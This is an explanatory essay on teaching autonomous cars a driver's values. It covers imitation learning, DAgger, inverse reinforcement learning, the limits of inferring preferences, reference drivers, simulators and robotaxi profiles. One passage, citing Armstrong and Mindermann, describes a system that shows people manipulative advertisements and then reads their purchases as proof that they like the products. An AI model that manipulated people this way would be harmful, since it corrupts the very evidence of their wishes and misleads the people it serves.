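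The kart kept falling off the track, and more training laps did not help. The person drove well, so the laps were very similar and contained few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Once small errors had carried the kart somewhere unfamiliar, the model had no examples to copy. A similar problem occurred in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the imitator got stuck whenever it was right next to one.

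Ross and colleagues derive an upper limit on the harm these errors can do. Suppose the task has T steps, each of which can do between 0 and 1 unit of harm, and the model picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator encounters. The model's expected total harm then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. T is squared because the model can go wrong at any of T steps, and a single error can lead it into unfamiliar situations, where it may keep making errors for up to T more steps.

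With an error rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the limit is 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100, a tenth of the highest possible total. If each error added one unit to the total and had no further effect, the figure would be Tε = 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, a thousand times smaller. At five decisions a second, 1,000 steps take 200 seconds.

The limit is the worst case, and many tasks will produce far fewer errors, but errors can grow at this rate. Ross and colleagues cite a prediction task in which each answer depends on the one before. With the same numbers, their formula for that task gives about 47 expected mistakes.

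The better a demonstrator behaves, the less a machine can learn from her about how to correct mistakes. For example, a considerate driver never ends up half a metre from a cyclist's handlebars, so her record doesn't show how she would get out of that position.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose. It collects examples from the situations that the machine gets itself into:

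1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the programmer trains a first model on the record.
2. The model performs the task while the computer records the situations it reaches.
3. The demonstrator supplies the action that he or she would have taken in each of them.
4. The programmer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new model.
5. The cycle repeats, and the programmer keeps the model that does best in a test.

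In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The results for Mario were better than with plain imitation, but even the best version covered an average distance of only 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long.

The limit for DAgger is uTε plus a constant, with ε now measured in the situations that the machine reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When u is 1, uTε is the 0.1 calculated above. For a car that drifts within its lane, u is small because a good driver can soon steer it back. If one mistake makes every later action go wrong, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

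DAgger suits a racing game better than a real car, because the early models make mistakes while they drive. Also, in step 3 the demonstrator no longer acts but looks at a situation and says what she would have done. Her answers are therefore scenario choices, with the same weaknesses. Tesla's plan to learn from drivers' interventions partly avoids this problem, because the driver actually takes the wheel, but she does so only when she notices something wrong.

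### Inferring the goals

Even a machine that copies without error can fail when its surroundings change. A robot that has learned to carry ladybirds to the window, as its owner does, will fail in a room without one. If it had worked out that she wants the ladybirds to survive, it could use the door. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer such goals and represents them as a reward, a number for how good a situation is from the person's point of view. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the field's original argument that a reward often describes behaviour much more briefly than a full list of actions. It also notes that inferred rewards have helped to guide self-driving vehicles in places they had not driven before.

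A common version of the method has two formulas:

R(b) = w₁f₁(b) + w₂f₂(b) + … + wₖfₖ(b)

P(b) = exp(β × R(b)) / (the sum of exp(β × R) over everything the person could have done)

Here b is a course of behaviour, such as the way a driver gets past a cyclist. Each f is a feature of that behaviour, such as the time lost, and each w is the value weight for that feature. The total reward R is the weighted sum of the features. In the second formula, behaviour with a higher total reward is more probable, and β measures how consistent the person is. If β is zero, she acts at random, and if it is very large, she nearly always does what she values most. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the logistic choice model that researchers use for scenario choices. Inverse reinforcement learning uses what the person did as evidence and compares it with everything else she could have done.

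Suppose a driver comes up behind a cyclist, and the program considers two profiles. A patient driver has weights of −0.1 for each second of delay and −1 for each point of danger to the cyclist. A hurried driver has weights of −0.3 and −0.5. With β = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| | Delay | Danger | Patient driver | Hurried driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0 seconds | 3 | 12% | 55% |
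| Slow down and pass wide | 4 seconds | 1 | 57% | 45% |
| Wait for a clear road | 20 seconds | 0 | 31% | 0.6% |

The program then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the driver's behaviour whether she is patient or hurried. A wide pass is weak evidence, because both kinds of driver often make one. But a patient driver is about 50 times more likely than a hurried one to wait for 20 seconds, so one such wait is almost enough to conclude that she is patient.

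### Nice and nasty drivers

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early example using driving. They could drive competently but didn't believe they could write down how much weight a good driver gives to speed, following distance, lane choice and so on, so they had a program work out the weights.

The program starts with an arbitrary way of driving. It then finds the weights under which the demonstration outscores every way of driving found so far by the widest margin, works out the best way to drive under those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until no weights make the demonstration score much better than everything in the collection. By then, some mixture of the collected ways of driving has nearly the same feature totals as the demonstration. That mixture must therefore do about as well as the demonstrator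 by the demonstrator's own standards, whatever they are, provided those standards depend only on the listed features.

One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles on a simulated highway. The car went at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, so the driver sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. The features were the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The table shows the approximate share of time the car spent in collision and the weight the program gave to collisions.

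| Style | Demonstrator | Learned driver | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hits as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

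The same method learned considerate and aggressive driving equally well, because it isn't designed to favour either. The researchers picked each learned driver by inspecting the candidates and judged the styles by eye, so the experiment doesn't measure how close the imitation was. It does show that the method can need very little data when the features are few and well chosen. In a separate test on a grid, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than programs that copied actions.

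The last row of the table shows the risk of reading a person's values from the weights. That demonstrator was ignoring other cars, but the program gave collisions a slightly positive weight, as if the driver liked them. Abbeel and Ng promise only that the learned driver will perform about as well as the demonstrator, and they say that the method may not recover the true reward.

Later methods mostly replaced the widest margin with the probability formula above, and recent work has made the calculation simpler. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits it into two standard tasks. The first estimates how likely the person is to take each action in each situation, as imitation learning already does, and the second finds values that would explain those probabilities. The simpler calculation doesn't remove the ambiguity, because different values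 can explain the same conduct.

### Why the driver slows near the school

Suppose a driver slows down every morning as she passes a school with a speed camera. She may care about the children, fear a fine, or do it out of habit. On school days the three explanations predict the same behaviour. If each makes it 95% likely that she slows down, a hundred more mornings will multiply all three probabilities by the same number and leave the program no wiser. It can tell them apart only when circumstances change:

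| Her reason | School day, camera working | School day, camera removed | Sunday, camera working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the children | Slows | Slows | Keeps her speed |
| Fears a fine | Slows | Keeps her speed | Slows |
| Habit | Slows | Slows | Slows |

Her reason matters when her car turns into a street where children are playing and there is no school or camera. The car will slow down if it has learned that she cares about children, but may not if it has learned to avoid fines. Real drivers probably have several of these reasons at once. If the designer recorded cameras and signs but not children, the program will attribute her behaviour to those.

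Some ambiguities are harmless. Doubling every weight while halving β changes no prediction, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect which action is best. Potential-based shaping also leaves behaviour unchanged. Roughly, a bonus for entering a street makes no difference if the driver loses the same amount on leaving it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a condition, from van der Laan and colleagues, under which the reward has only one solution. The researcher must know of some way of acting that has an expected reward of zero in every situation. That would be a reasonable convention for many tasks, but it is an assumption the researcher adds to the evidence.

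Inattention is a more practical problem. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her path passes a laptop at various distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't mind coffee near the laptop or was too busy to think about it. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which measures how much attention the person paid to it, so the formula contains the product of attention and weight, βᵢwᵢ. If that product is close to zero, either the attention or the weight may be low, and analysing the same demonstrations further can't settle which.

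Their robot therefore looks for features the user may have neglected and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. It measures how much each feature varied across the demonstrations, assuming that people keep a feature steady when they are attending to it, and compares this variation with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter. When a feature seems neglected, the robot tells the user, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. In a simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests let the robot recover people's weights significantly better than random requests or no requests.

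The same approach could help a car whose driver leaves very different gaps when she passes cyclists. But if she has just learned that the car is unsure how much room to leave, she will probably pass the next cyclist more carefully than usual. Her new demonstrations may show what she thinks she ought to do, and the car would need a rule for whether to give them more weight than a year of ordinary driving. The coffee task avoids this problem because few people feel moral pressure to change how they treat a laptop.

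Lack of skill can look like a preference too. A new driver who brakes hard may want a smooth ride but not yet know how to brake gently. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier attempts to allow for people's mistakes assumed that their behaviour stays fixed over time. The paper instead tries to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. This matters for a newly bought car because its first demonstrations would come from an owner who was still getting used to the controls.

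### Goals and irrationality

In the school example, watching the driver in new circumstances seemed to settle the question only because the table was based on the assumption that she acts sensibly on whatever reason she has. But a driver who cares about the children might also slow down on a Sunday because she has forgotten what day it is. If she can make mistakes, the program has to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it from the same behaviour.

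Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's values and how she acts on them. They represent her values as a reward, and her rationality and biases as a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. A user who carries ladybirds to the window may love them and act sensibly, or she may hate them and always act against her own goals. She may also want nothing and simply react to ladybirds in this way.

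More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the machine can predict what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, it could still be unable to determine what she wants. Whatever it did on her behalf, its conduct would be at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward that fits her behaviour.

Preferring simpler theories does not rule out the theory about hating ladybirds. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a theory's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so a theory and its exact opposite are about equally simple. The theory that she merely reacts is among the simplest of all. A sensible theory of a human being is probably longer, because it has to include how often she forgets things, how irrelevant numbers sway her,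 and many other quirks. The results about the simple theories hold for any reasonable programming language. The greater length of the sensible theory is a conjecture, though the argument for it is persuasive.

They also give a less far-fetched example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and believe from his confidence that he has the winning cards. These goals are opposites, but either would make her choice reasonable. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards could show which goal she has, but only if she acts sensibly on that occasion.

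### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how people tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a designer can build some of them into the machine. For example, the assumption that people usually don't act against their own goals would be enough to dismiss the secret hater of ladybirds.

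This reply works well against the bizarre theories and less well against the plausible ones. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, mention a smoker who is trying to quit and failing. A program that treats deviations from a person's goals as random noise may conclude that he wants to smoke, because he does it so regularly. To conclude that he wants to stop, it needs an assumption about weakness of will, and reasonable people could disagree about when to apply it. A driver who speeds every morning and regrets it every evening is much the same. (Which of the two preferences a machine should serve is a further question.)

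*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that a wrong model of how people act almost always leads to wrong rewards. In some continuous tasks, including steering, even a tiny error in the model can lead to an enormous error in the inferred weights. Nothing in the calculation reveals the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that a method with the wrong model still produces a well-defined reward, which need not be the person's.

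Schwarzer and colleagues learn the connection between goals and behaviour instead of assuming it. They collect examples of behaviour from tasks where the goal is already known, and train a model to predict the goal from the behaviour. The behaviour can be clumsy or just a gesture, as long as people behave the same way when the machine is in use. The method scored close to the maximum on an existing test with irrational behaviour, and did well on simulated robot tasks such as picking up and placing an object.

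For a robot arm, this is a good answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, because a researcher can tell people where to put the object and then record how they do it. Moral values are harder, because a researcher can't give a driver a sincere concern for cyclists and then record how she drives. The researcher would need drivers whose values he already knew, presumably from questionnaires or interviews, and any errors in those would pass into the model.

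The other common reply is to ask the user directly. Strictly speaking, the proof still applies, because an answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the machine can learn from it only by assuming that she understands herself and is telling the truth. Lyngs and colleagues add that people's answers can depend on whether the question mentions gains or losses. Asking is still useful because answers and conduct tend to mislead in different ways. A driver may exaggerate her concern for children when asked, but she has no such motive when driving on an empty road with no camera. If she says she slows down for children, and she does so at playgrounds but not outside an empty school, the simplest assumptions about her are probably good enough for a car to act on. When her words and conduct disagree, the machine has no neutral way to choose between them.

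A machine that acts on its conclusions also affects the evidence it collects later. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. An ethics bot could make a similar mistake without manipulating anyone. If it has chosen environmentally friendly fuel for its owner for a year, it could take her fuel receipts as evidence of her commitment to the environment, even though the bot made those choices. It would have to exclude those receipts from its evidence or sometimes let her choose the fuel herself.

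## Training an autonomous car on a reference person

The software researcher Dirk Riehle wanted a car to make life-and-death decisions for its driver, where an ethics bot might only pick its owner's fuel. In *The Argument Against a Moral Machine in Autonomous Driving*, he defines a moral machine as one that encodes a driver's moral values so that its decisions accurately reflect them. His example is a car that must choose between running over an old lady, running over three children and killing its own driver. Riehle thinks the decision has to be the driver's, even if the driver is sound asleep, so the machine has to know what the driver would decide.

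He wants people to remain responsible, so that they can't say the autonomous driving unit ran over the old lady and they didn't. In a later post, *Don’t blame the AI; it’s on you*, he applies the same principle to people who follow an AI's advice, arguing that delegating a task to a machine doesn't absolve anyone.

Riehle expected carmakers and their suppliers to love the project, since it might spare them lawsuits from people their cars had hurt. Every company he approached turned him down for the same reason. They told him that consumers would never buy a car that made them say who should die in a crash, and would want to believe that the machine was responsible.

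This was a plausible guess about customers, and it counts more against asking the question than against the machine. A car that learned from its owner's driving would never have to ask, but Riehle wanted to hold the owner responsible, and that would then be harder. An owner who answers that she would save the children rather than the old ladies has made a decision, which she hasn't done by driving to work for a year while her car recorded how she used the pedals. To preserve Riehle's argument, the car would have to show her what it had learned and get her agreement, so she would again face the question the carmakers didn't want to ask.

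### Values carried on a phone

Riehle had given up on the project when a friend suggested that soon nobody would own a car. In *The Argument For a Moral Machine in Autonomous Driving*, he considers what would happen if people took the next free robotaxi instead. The taxi company would then have to decide whom to kill, and it would think about money. It has no contract with the old lady or the children, but it does have one with its passengers. It would probably use that contract to limit what it owes if they die, which would make a passenger's death the easiest outcome for the company to manage.

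Passengers would not accept this, and Riehle expects them to demand to decide for themselves. They would store their moral values on a device and transfer them to the car at the start of the ride, which should be as easy as tapping a phone on a reader. He isn't sure this can be done, and he grants that society may disagree.

The financial argument is shaky, because a taxi company known for sacrificing passengers would soon lose customers, and the law may not let a contract limit liability for a death. The company might just as easily favour its passengers. Riehle still has a point, because somebody else's interests will shape the car's choice if the passengers' values don't.

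A reader, Martin Stein, liked the proposal but wanted a different way to enter the values. He would let people press a pedal to make the car drive more aggressively. The pedal could later become a slider, and eventually a setting in a passenger profile. Riehle wasn't sure he understood. He asked, without getting an answer, whether this meant working out what the car should do in a problem situation by observing the driver in action, instead of using a questionnaire filled out in an armchair.

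Stein's pedal is somewhere between a setting and a demonstration. The passenger reacts to what the car is doing, so she doesn't have to imagine anything, but she can only ask for more or less of the same behavior. If she presses the pedal whenever she is late for a train, the car can learn how much she hurries, and perhaps how much she will let other people put up with so that she can hurry, but not whether she would rather hit an old lady or three children.

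### Bendel's narrower version

Bendel's work contains most of this idea. According to Robophilosophy's *Development of a Morality Menu*, a machine with a morality menu behaves in detail as its owner would. In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, Bendel counts among simple moral machines those that reach correct decisions through observation and by analysing stored cases. Combining the two would give a machine that observes its owner and behaves as she does.

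But Bendel would not let this machine make Riehle's decision. He classes a self-driving car in an accident with people as a complex moral machine, and he thinks that even humans of great moral competence can hardly master such situations. In *Der Roboter im Roboter*, he rejects cars that weigh people against each other to decide who lives, and he rejects a random draw as well. Frank Rinderknecht, then head of the Swiss concept-car firm Rinspeed, suggested an intuitive machine to him, and Bendel says only that one can think about it. (A car that imitated a person's reactions, without comparing the victims, might be the nearest thing to one.)

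Bendel allows a car some moral choices, but only about animals. In his decision tree, the car brakes for any human. For animals, it considers the species, avoids the bigger ones, takes special care with rare ones and ignores insects. He notes that many people would more readily accept driving over a giant tarantula than over a newborn kitten. A reference person could fill in the part of the tree about animals. The car would brake for people whatever its owner did, and would learn from her which animals she brakes for when nobody is close behind. This use of the method is modest, but it stays within soft ethics.

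### Recording ordinary driving

To train a car on a reference person, an engineer would choose the person, record her ordinary driving, and add simulator sessions for rare events. The engineer would then fit a model by imitation or inverse reinforcement learning, test it on situations that were not in the training data, and let the reference person correct it. The learning methods already exist, and most of the difficulty is in the data.

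A recording of the reference person's driving contains far fewer separate examples than readings. An hour's driving a day, at five readings a second, gives 18,000 readings. If she passes three cyclists in that hour and each pass takes ten seconds, only 150 readings show how she treats cyclists. Those amount to just three examples, because readings a fifth of a second apart are nearly identical. In 250 such days she passes 750 cyclists, which is plenty for estimating her average behavior. But if the engineer sorts the passes by four yes-or-no conditions, such as rain and oncoming traffic, the 16 combinations have an average of about 47 examples each, and the rare ones have fewer.

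The useful measurements are simple. The car can record the reference person's speed in a street with parked cars and children, and her following distance in seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a two-second gap is about 28 metres and a one-second gap about 14. The car can also record how often she stops for someone waiting at the kerb when she doesn't have to. PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?* adds when and how quickly to merge, and how long to wait before honking at a car in front that doesn't move when the light turns green.

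The car's controls barely record some of what the reference person does. In *The moral of the machine*, an interview with the website Teachtoday, Bendel calls city driving a form of communication in which people wave, wink and smile. This is one reason he would keep autonomous cars on motorways. If the reference person waves a pedestrian across, the pedals record only that she stopped. A car that copied the stop without the wave might leave the pedestrian unsure whether to cross.

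Ordinary driving can still reveal a value weight. Suppose a driver behind a cyclist can pass at once with one metre of room, or wait and pass with one and a half. In the recorded drives, she waits when the delay will be under about ten seconds and otherwise passes at once. At ten seconds the two options must be worth about the same to her, so she values the extra half metre for the cyclist at about ten seconds of her own time, or 20 seconds a metre. A neighbour who waits only for delays under about three seconds has a rate of 6 seconds a metre. The difference between them is moral because each is weighing their own time against a danger that falls mostly on the cyclist.

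Recordings of her driving don't show how much a cyclist's safety is worth to her, because a fairly considerate driver and a callous one can drive identically if they hold different beliefs about the risk. Suppose that the closer pass raises the chance of a serious injury by one in ten million, and that she accepts a delay of at most ten seconds to avoid it. By proportion, she would accept 100 million seconds, a little over three years, to avoid one certain injury. But she doesn't know the true risk. If she believes that it is one in a thousand, the same ten seconds imply that she would accept only 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, to avoid a certain injury.

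A more basic problem is that Riehle's case sets the driver's life against other people's, while in the cyclist example her own life is hardly at risk. She could pass 10,000 cyclists without revealing whether she would steer into a wall to save one, because a model can't estimate how much weight she gives to a consideration that never varies in the data.

### How many crashes one driver supplies

In 2013, the United States had 77 traffic injuries and 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven. At those rates, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year can expect about one injury in 108 years and one death in 7,600 years. These figures are only a rough guide to one driver's experience, because a crash may involve several vehicles and injure several people. Even if the rates have since halved or doubled, injuries and deaths would still be rare for one driver.

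A year's recording of a driver would have about a 99% chance of containing no injury. Forty years of recording would still have about a 69% chance of containing none, if injuries are independent of one another. Most crashes that injure someone involve no choice between victims. If one in a hundred did, which is only a guess to show the scale, the car would have to record its driver for nearly 11,000 years, on average, to capture one.

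Pooling data from many drivers would give a manufacturer enough injury cases to study, but not enough from any one driver to distinguish her values from anyone else's. With 3,250 drivers, it could expect about 30 injuries in a year, and might learn from them how people behave just before a crash. But nearly every driver would contribute either no cases or only one.

Even the rare recording of a crash might not show the reference person's values. Bendel remarks that full braking often comes too late, and that the driver then wrenches the wheel round in despair or spots a way out in a moment of clarity. In the PBS article, the roboticist Aaron Steinfeld says a driver has a second or two to grasp the situation and act. The recorded response is therefore partly a reflex, whereas Riehle's machine is supposed to reflect moral values.

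### Adding the simulator

A simulator can present the driver with twenty emergencies in an hour, as many as she would meet on the road in more than 2,000 years at the injury rate above. It can also include milder events that she might meet once in a few years, such as a car door opening in front of a cyclist or a deer at dusk. At the extreme end, a team at the University of Osnabrück had people drive through a foggy virtual suburb where they faced unavoidable dilemmas involving objects, animals and humans, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

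The frequency of emergencies is also a weakness. Someone who meets one every three minutes will drive with a foot over the brake, so the model will overestimate how alert she normally is. Spreading the same 20 events over ten hours would be better, but that is a lot of time to ask of a car buyer.

The engineer then has to combine the owner's everyday driving and her simulated emergencies in one model, and he has to decide how heavily to weight each, a choice she will probably never hear about. A year of commuting gives 4.5 million readings. If each emergency lasts three seconds, all 20 give 300, or one reading in 15,000. A program that minimises its total error across all the readings could be wrong about every emergency while adding almost nothing to that total, so the engineer has to count the emergencies more heavily. Counting each emergency reading 15,000 times would give an hour or so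 of simulation the same weight as a year on the road. There is no correct number, and his choice depends on how much he trusts the way she behaves in a simulator.

### Testing the model

A fair test uses whole trips that the engineer kept out of the training data. If he picks test readings at random from the full recording, nearly every one will closely match a training reading taken a fifth of a second earlier or later, and the model will score very well even if it has learned nothing general. A harder test leaves out a whole kind of situation, for example by training the model without any school streets and checking whether it predicts how she drives past a school.

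The personal model also has to predict her choices better than a model of the average driver does. Suppose there are 200 test encounters in which she could yield or go first. The personal model predicts her choice in 168 of them (84%), and the average driver's model in 164. After a year of recording, the personal model is right in only four more encounters, and that could easily be luck. She also isn't perfectly consistent. If she would make the same choice on another day in only 176 of the 200, no model can be expected to do much better than 176. The personal model's four extra correct predictions are a third of the 12 needed to reach that limit.

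Rare events are the hardest to test. If the model matched the driver in all 20 of a new set of simulated emergencies, the engineer could say with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to below 1% would take about 300 emergencies without a mismatch, which would give the driver far more practice at emergencies than most drivers ever get.

PBS mentions a proposal to give self-driving cars their own driving test. Much of what a learner driver has to know is rigid rules, which machines memorise easily. They are worse at judgement calls, so the test would have to concentrate on those. A car with a reference person could take a further test, with an examiner who knows what that person would have done.

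### Letting the person correct it

After the tests, the owner rides in the car and corrects it. She might take over the controls, use something like Stein's pedal, or review a few of the day's decisions in the evening and mark the ones she disagrees with. The evening review is slower, but it is the only method that lets her consider a decision calmly and know what she is approving, so it comes closest to the responsibility Riehle wanted.

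The reference person's corrections may not agree with her own driving. A one-second gap can feel safe to her when she has a foot on the brake but alarming when she is reading a book. If she keeps asking for a longer gap, the model will come to describe how she wants to be driven rather than how she drives. This is fine for comfort, and probably an improvement, but the car is then no longer copying her in the sense that Riehle and Bendel had in mind.

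The owner can also fail to correct the car when she should. Wendy Ju, who studied how people interact with automated cars at Stanford, told PBS about a ride in which the car began to drift out of its lane. Ju assumed that it would notice and recover, as a sleepy driver might, but it didn't. Robots that usually act like people can give the false impression that they always will. A car trained on its owner would give this impression especially strongly, because it would take the bend by the church exactly as she does. She might then expect it to share her common sense on a road for which it has no examples.

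### Driving style and ethics

A car can feel like its owner without sharing her values. Much of what people recognise as their own driving affects only those inside the car:

| Habit | Effect on passengers | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cornering on an empty road | Fun or nausea | Almost none |
| Sharp braking at lights | A jolt | Less time for the car behind to stop |
| A short gap to the car ahead | Some risk | Risk to the people in front, and pressure on their driver |
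| Little room for cyclists | Time saved | Nearly all the risk |
| Letting other cars merge | Seconds lost | Seconds gained |

The first row is a matter of comfort and style, and other people have little reason to care what the car copies there. The last two rows are mainly about ethics. The rows in between involve both, so a car can't separate its habits into style and ethics and personalise only one.

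Stein's pedal treats the whole table as a single scale from gentle to aggressive, and Tesla's speed profiles do much the same. Many drivers may fit such a scale, but one might corner fast and still leave cyclists two metres of room. A program with one number for aggressiveness would put her somewhere in the middle. It would take bends more slowly than she likes, a mistake about her taste, and pass cyclists more closely than she ever would, a mistake about her ethics that only the cyclist would notice.

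For the same reason, a satisfied passenger is weak evidence that the car has learned her morals. She can feel how the car brakes and takes bends, but she may be looking at her phone when it fails to stop for a man at the kerb. To check whether the car has learned her morals, researchers would have to measure what it does to people outside it and compare that with what the reference person did in similar encounters.

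The potential passengers Intel's team described want a car that drives the way they do, even where they break the law. Presumably they want it to copy both their driving style and their conduct towards other people. A designer can give them most of this by copying style freely and copying conduct towards others only where it meets a minimum standard. If the minimum distance for passing a cyclist is a metre and a half, an owner who usually leaves two metres gets a car that leaves two, and one who usually leaves 80 centimetres gets a car that leaves a metre and a half. The second owner's car copies him less faithfully, but it's hard to see how he could justify a complaint about that in public.

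### Whose driving to copy

So far the reference person has been the owner, the natural choice for a private car because she has a driving record and will have to live with the result. Bendel could leave the choice to the market for a robot vacuum cleaner, but a car endangers many people who didn't buy it. If every car copied its owner, reactions would be faster but driving would be about as considerate as it is now, and a good part of the case for autonomous cars is that they might do better than that.

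Passengers are a more awkward choice of reference person. PBS lists older people and people with certain disabilities among those who stand to gain most from self-driving cars, and many of them don't drive. A blind man, for example, has no driving of his own to record. He could answer a questionnaire, give an interview, or name someone else as his reference person, perhaps a daughter whose driving he has trusted for years. The last option is quite attractive because he knows her driving as a passenger, and he will also be a passenger in the autonomous car.

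Using a professional driver as the reference person would reduce a different problem, which is that the model can't easily distinguish clumsiness from indifference when an ordinary owner passes too close to a cyclist. A driving instructor makes fewer clumsy mistakes, so more of what she does is intentional. Steinfeld points out that airline pilots are highly trained and regularly evaluated, and a manufacturer could choose its reference drivers in the same way. But skilled drivers aren't necessarily kind, and some professionals work under pressures that lead to habits the car shouldn't learn. A courier paid by the parcel, for example, may drive skilfully but impatiently.

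Another candidate is a moral exemplar, a person chosen for good character. Iyad Rahwan, a co-creator of the Moral Machine, told PBS that machines are a bit like children, and that "the right people" have to teach them. Bendel had considered a version of this in *Über gute und böse Maschinen* (2013), an article for the Swiss magazine ict. A self-learning machine would acquire exemplary traits, as virtue ethics recommends, and the right action would follow from how these traits interact, though he doubted that the action would always be good.

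There are practical reasons to share his doubt. People earn a reputation for goodness by helping the sick or the poor, which is little evidence of how they drive. Somebody would also have to choose the reference person, and users who disagree about ethics are likely to disagree about that too. Even the best human example has limits. Rahwan describes a lorry heading for five pedestrians, where a self-driving car could save them by driving into its path and killing its own passenger. Nobody expects a human driver to do this, so a car trained on human driving would be very unlikely to do it either, though many people would consider that an advantage.

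A car can't simply start from a human example and improve on it as AlphaGo did. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned from millions of positions in human games, then got better by playing against itself. This was possible because every game of Go has a winner. There is no final score for comparing two ways of passing a cyclist, so someone has to judge which is better, and whoever does so becomes the real reference person.

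Using a panel of reference people would keep the car from depending on one person's character. Several people could drive the same routes or judge traffic scenarios like those that NC State researchers wrote. AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions* presents these scenarios as a way to collect training data for driverless cars. The car would have a clear norm to follow if nine out of ten members stopped for a pedestrian at the kerb, but could leave the choice to its owner if they split five to five.

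The engineer has to be careful how he combines the panel members' driving. If a branch lies in the road, and half the panel steers left round it (−1 on a scale from −1 to 1) and half steers right (+1), the average is 0 and the car drives straight into the branch. Averaging is safe for quantities such as the gap to the car in front, where a value between two sensible ones is also sensible. For choices between separate manoeuvres, the panel should vote.

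For a private car, combining the panel and the owner looks best. The panel would set the minimum and the starting values, and the car would move away from them only as evidence about the owner accumulates. The car would reflect her character less than Riehle wanted, at least in emergencies, where her record would be too thin to change how it behaves, but nobody has enough data on her to do better there.

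### Shared cars and robotaxis

Riehle's friend was partly right. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. The passenger chooses the destination, and the company's software determines how the car drives. Bendel also foresaw cars that anyone could use, and imagined them as platforms whose characteristics the user could set.

A profile that travels on a phone would have to store results, such as a gap of two seconds or a metre and a half of space for a cyclist, or the value weights behind them. Pedal and steering movements wouldn't transfer between vehicles, because a van takes longer to stop than a small car and turns differently. This favours inverse reinforcement learning over plain imitation. All taxi companies would also have to agree on what the entries mean, a problem that Giller's markup language left open.

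An owned car has a record of its owner's driving, but a taxi can't verify that the profile on a passenger's phone is really hers. A passenger who is late could buy or borrow a more aggressive profile than her own, and if enough people did this, the profiles would reflect what passengers want when other people bear the risk. A company could limit the damage by accepting only profiles within a narrow range. It would probably want to do this anyway, since it can't thoroughly test a new way of driving for each customer.

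When several people share the ride, it is also unclear whose ethics the car should follow. In the cycling example, one neighbour would wait 20 seconds to give a cyclist an extra metre of room, and the other would wait 6. If the car used their average of 13, it would wait up to 6.5 seconds for the extra half metre, which one of them would find pushy and the other slow. It would be simpler to follow whichever passenger is more considerate to people outside. The impatient neighbour would lose at most ten seconds for each cyclist, and the cyclist would be safer.

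That rule fails in a crash. If the car follows one passenger's profile and sacrifices its occupants to save a group of pedestrians, it sacrifices the other passenger too. A father might make that choice for himself but never for the child beside him, and a stranger sharing the taxi has not agreed to it. Riehle's argument that the decision belongs to the driver does not clearly apply here, because the two passengers have an equal claim to be the driver and neither is driving.

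Bendel expects people to send their cars out empty, for example to fetch a pizza. But the owner's profile comes from journeys on which she was at risk herself. When she braked for an oncoming lorry, she protected both herself and the lorry driver, and the recording can't show how much of her caution was for her own sake. If most of it was, a car that had correctly inferred her goals would drive less carefully when empty, because it would have only other people to protect.

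## Whether to copy what users say, do or endorse

A car that learns from its owner's driving also picks up the habits she wants to lose. Suppose a driver drives at 60 kilometres an hour most mornings on a road where the limit is 50. She thinks this is wrong and wants her next car to keep to the limit. The car would speed if its program imitated her driving, but not if it followed her answers about how it should drive.

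She isn't contradicting herself, because her conduct and her answers respond to different questions:

| Question | Her answer | Where a machine might look for it |
|---|---|---|
| What would you do? | About 60, since she is usually late | Her driving |
| What should you do? | 50 | A questionnaire about her principles |
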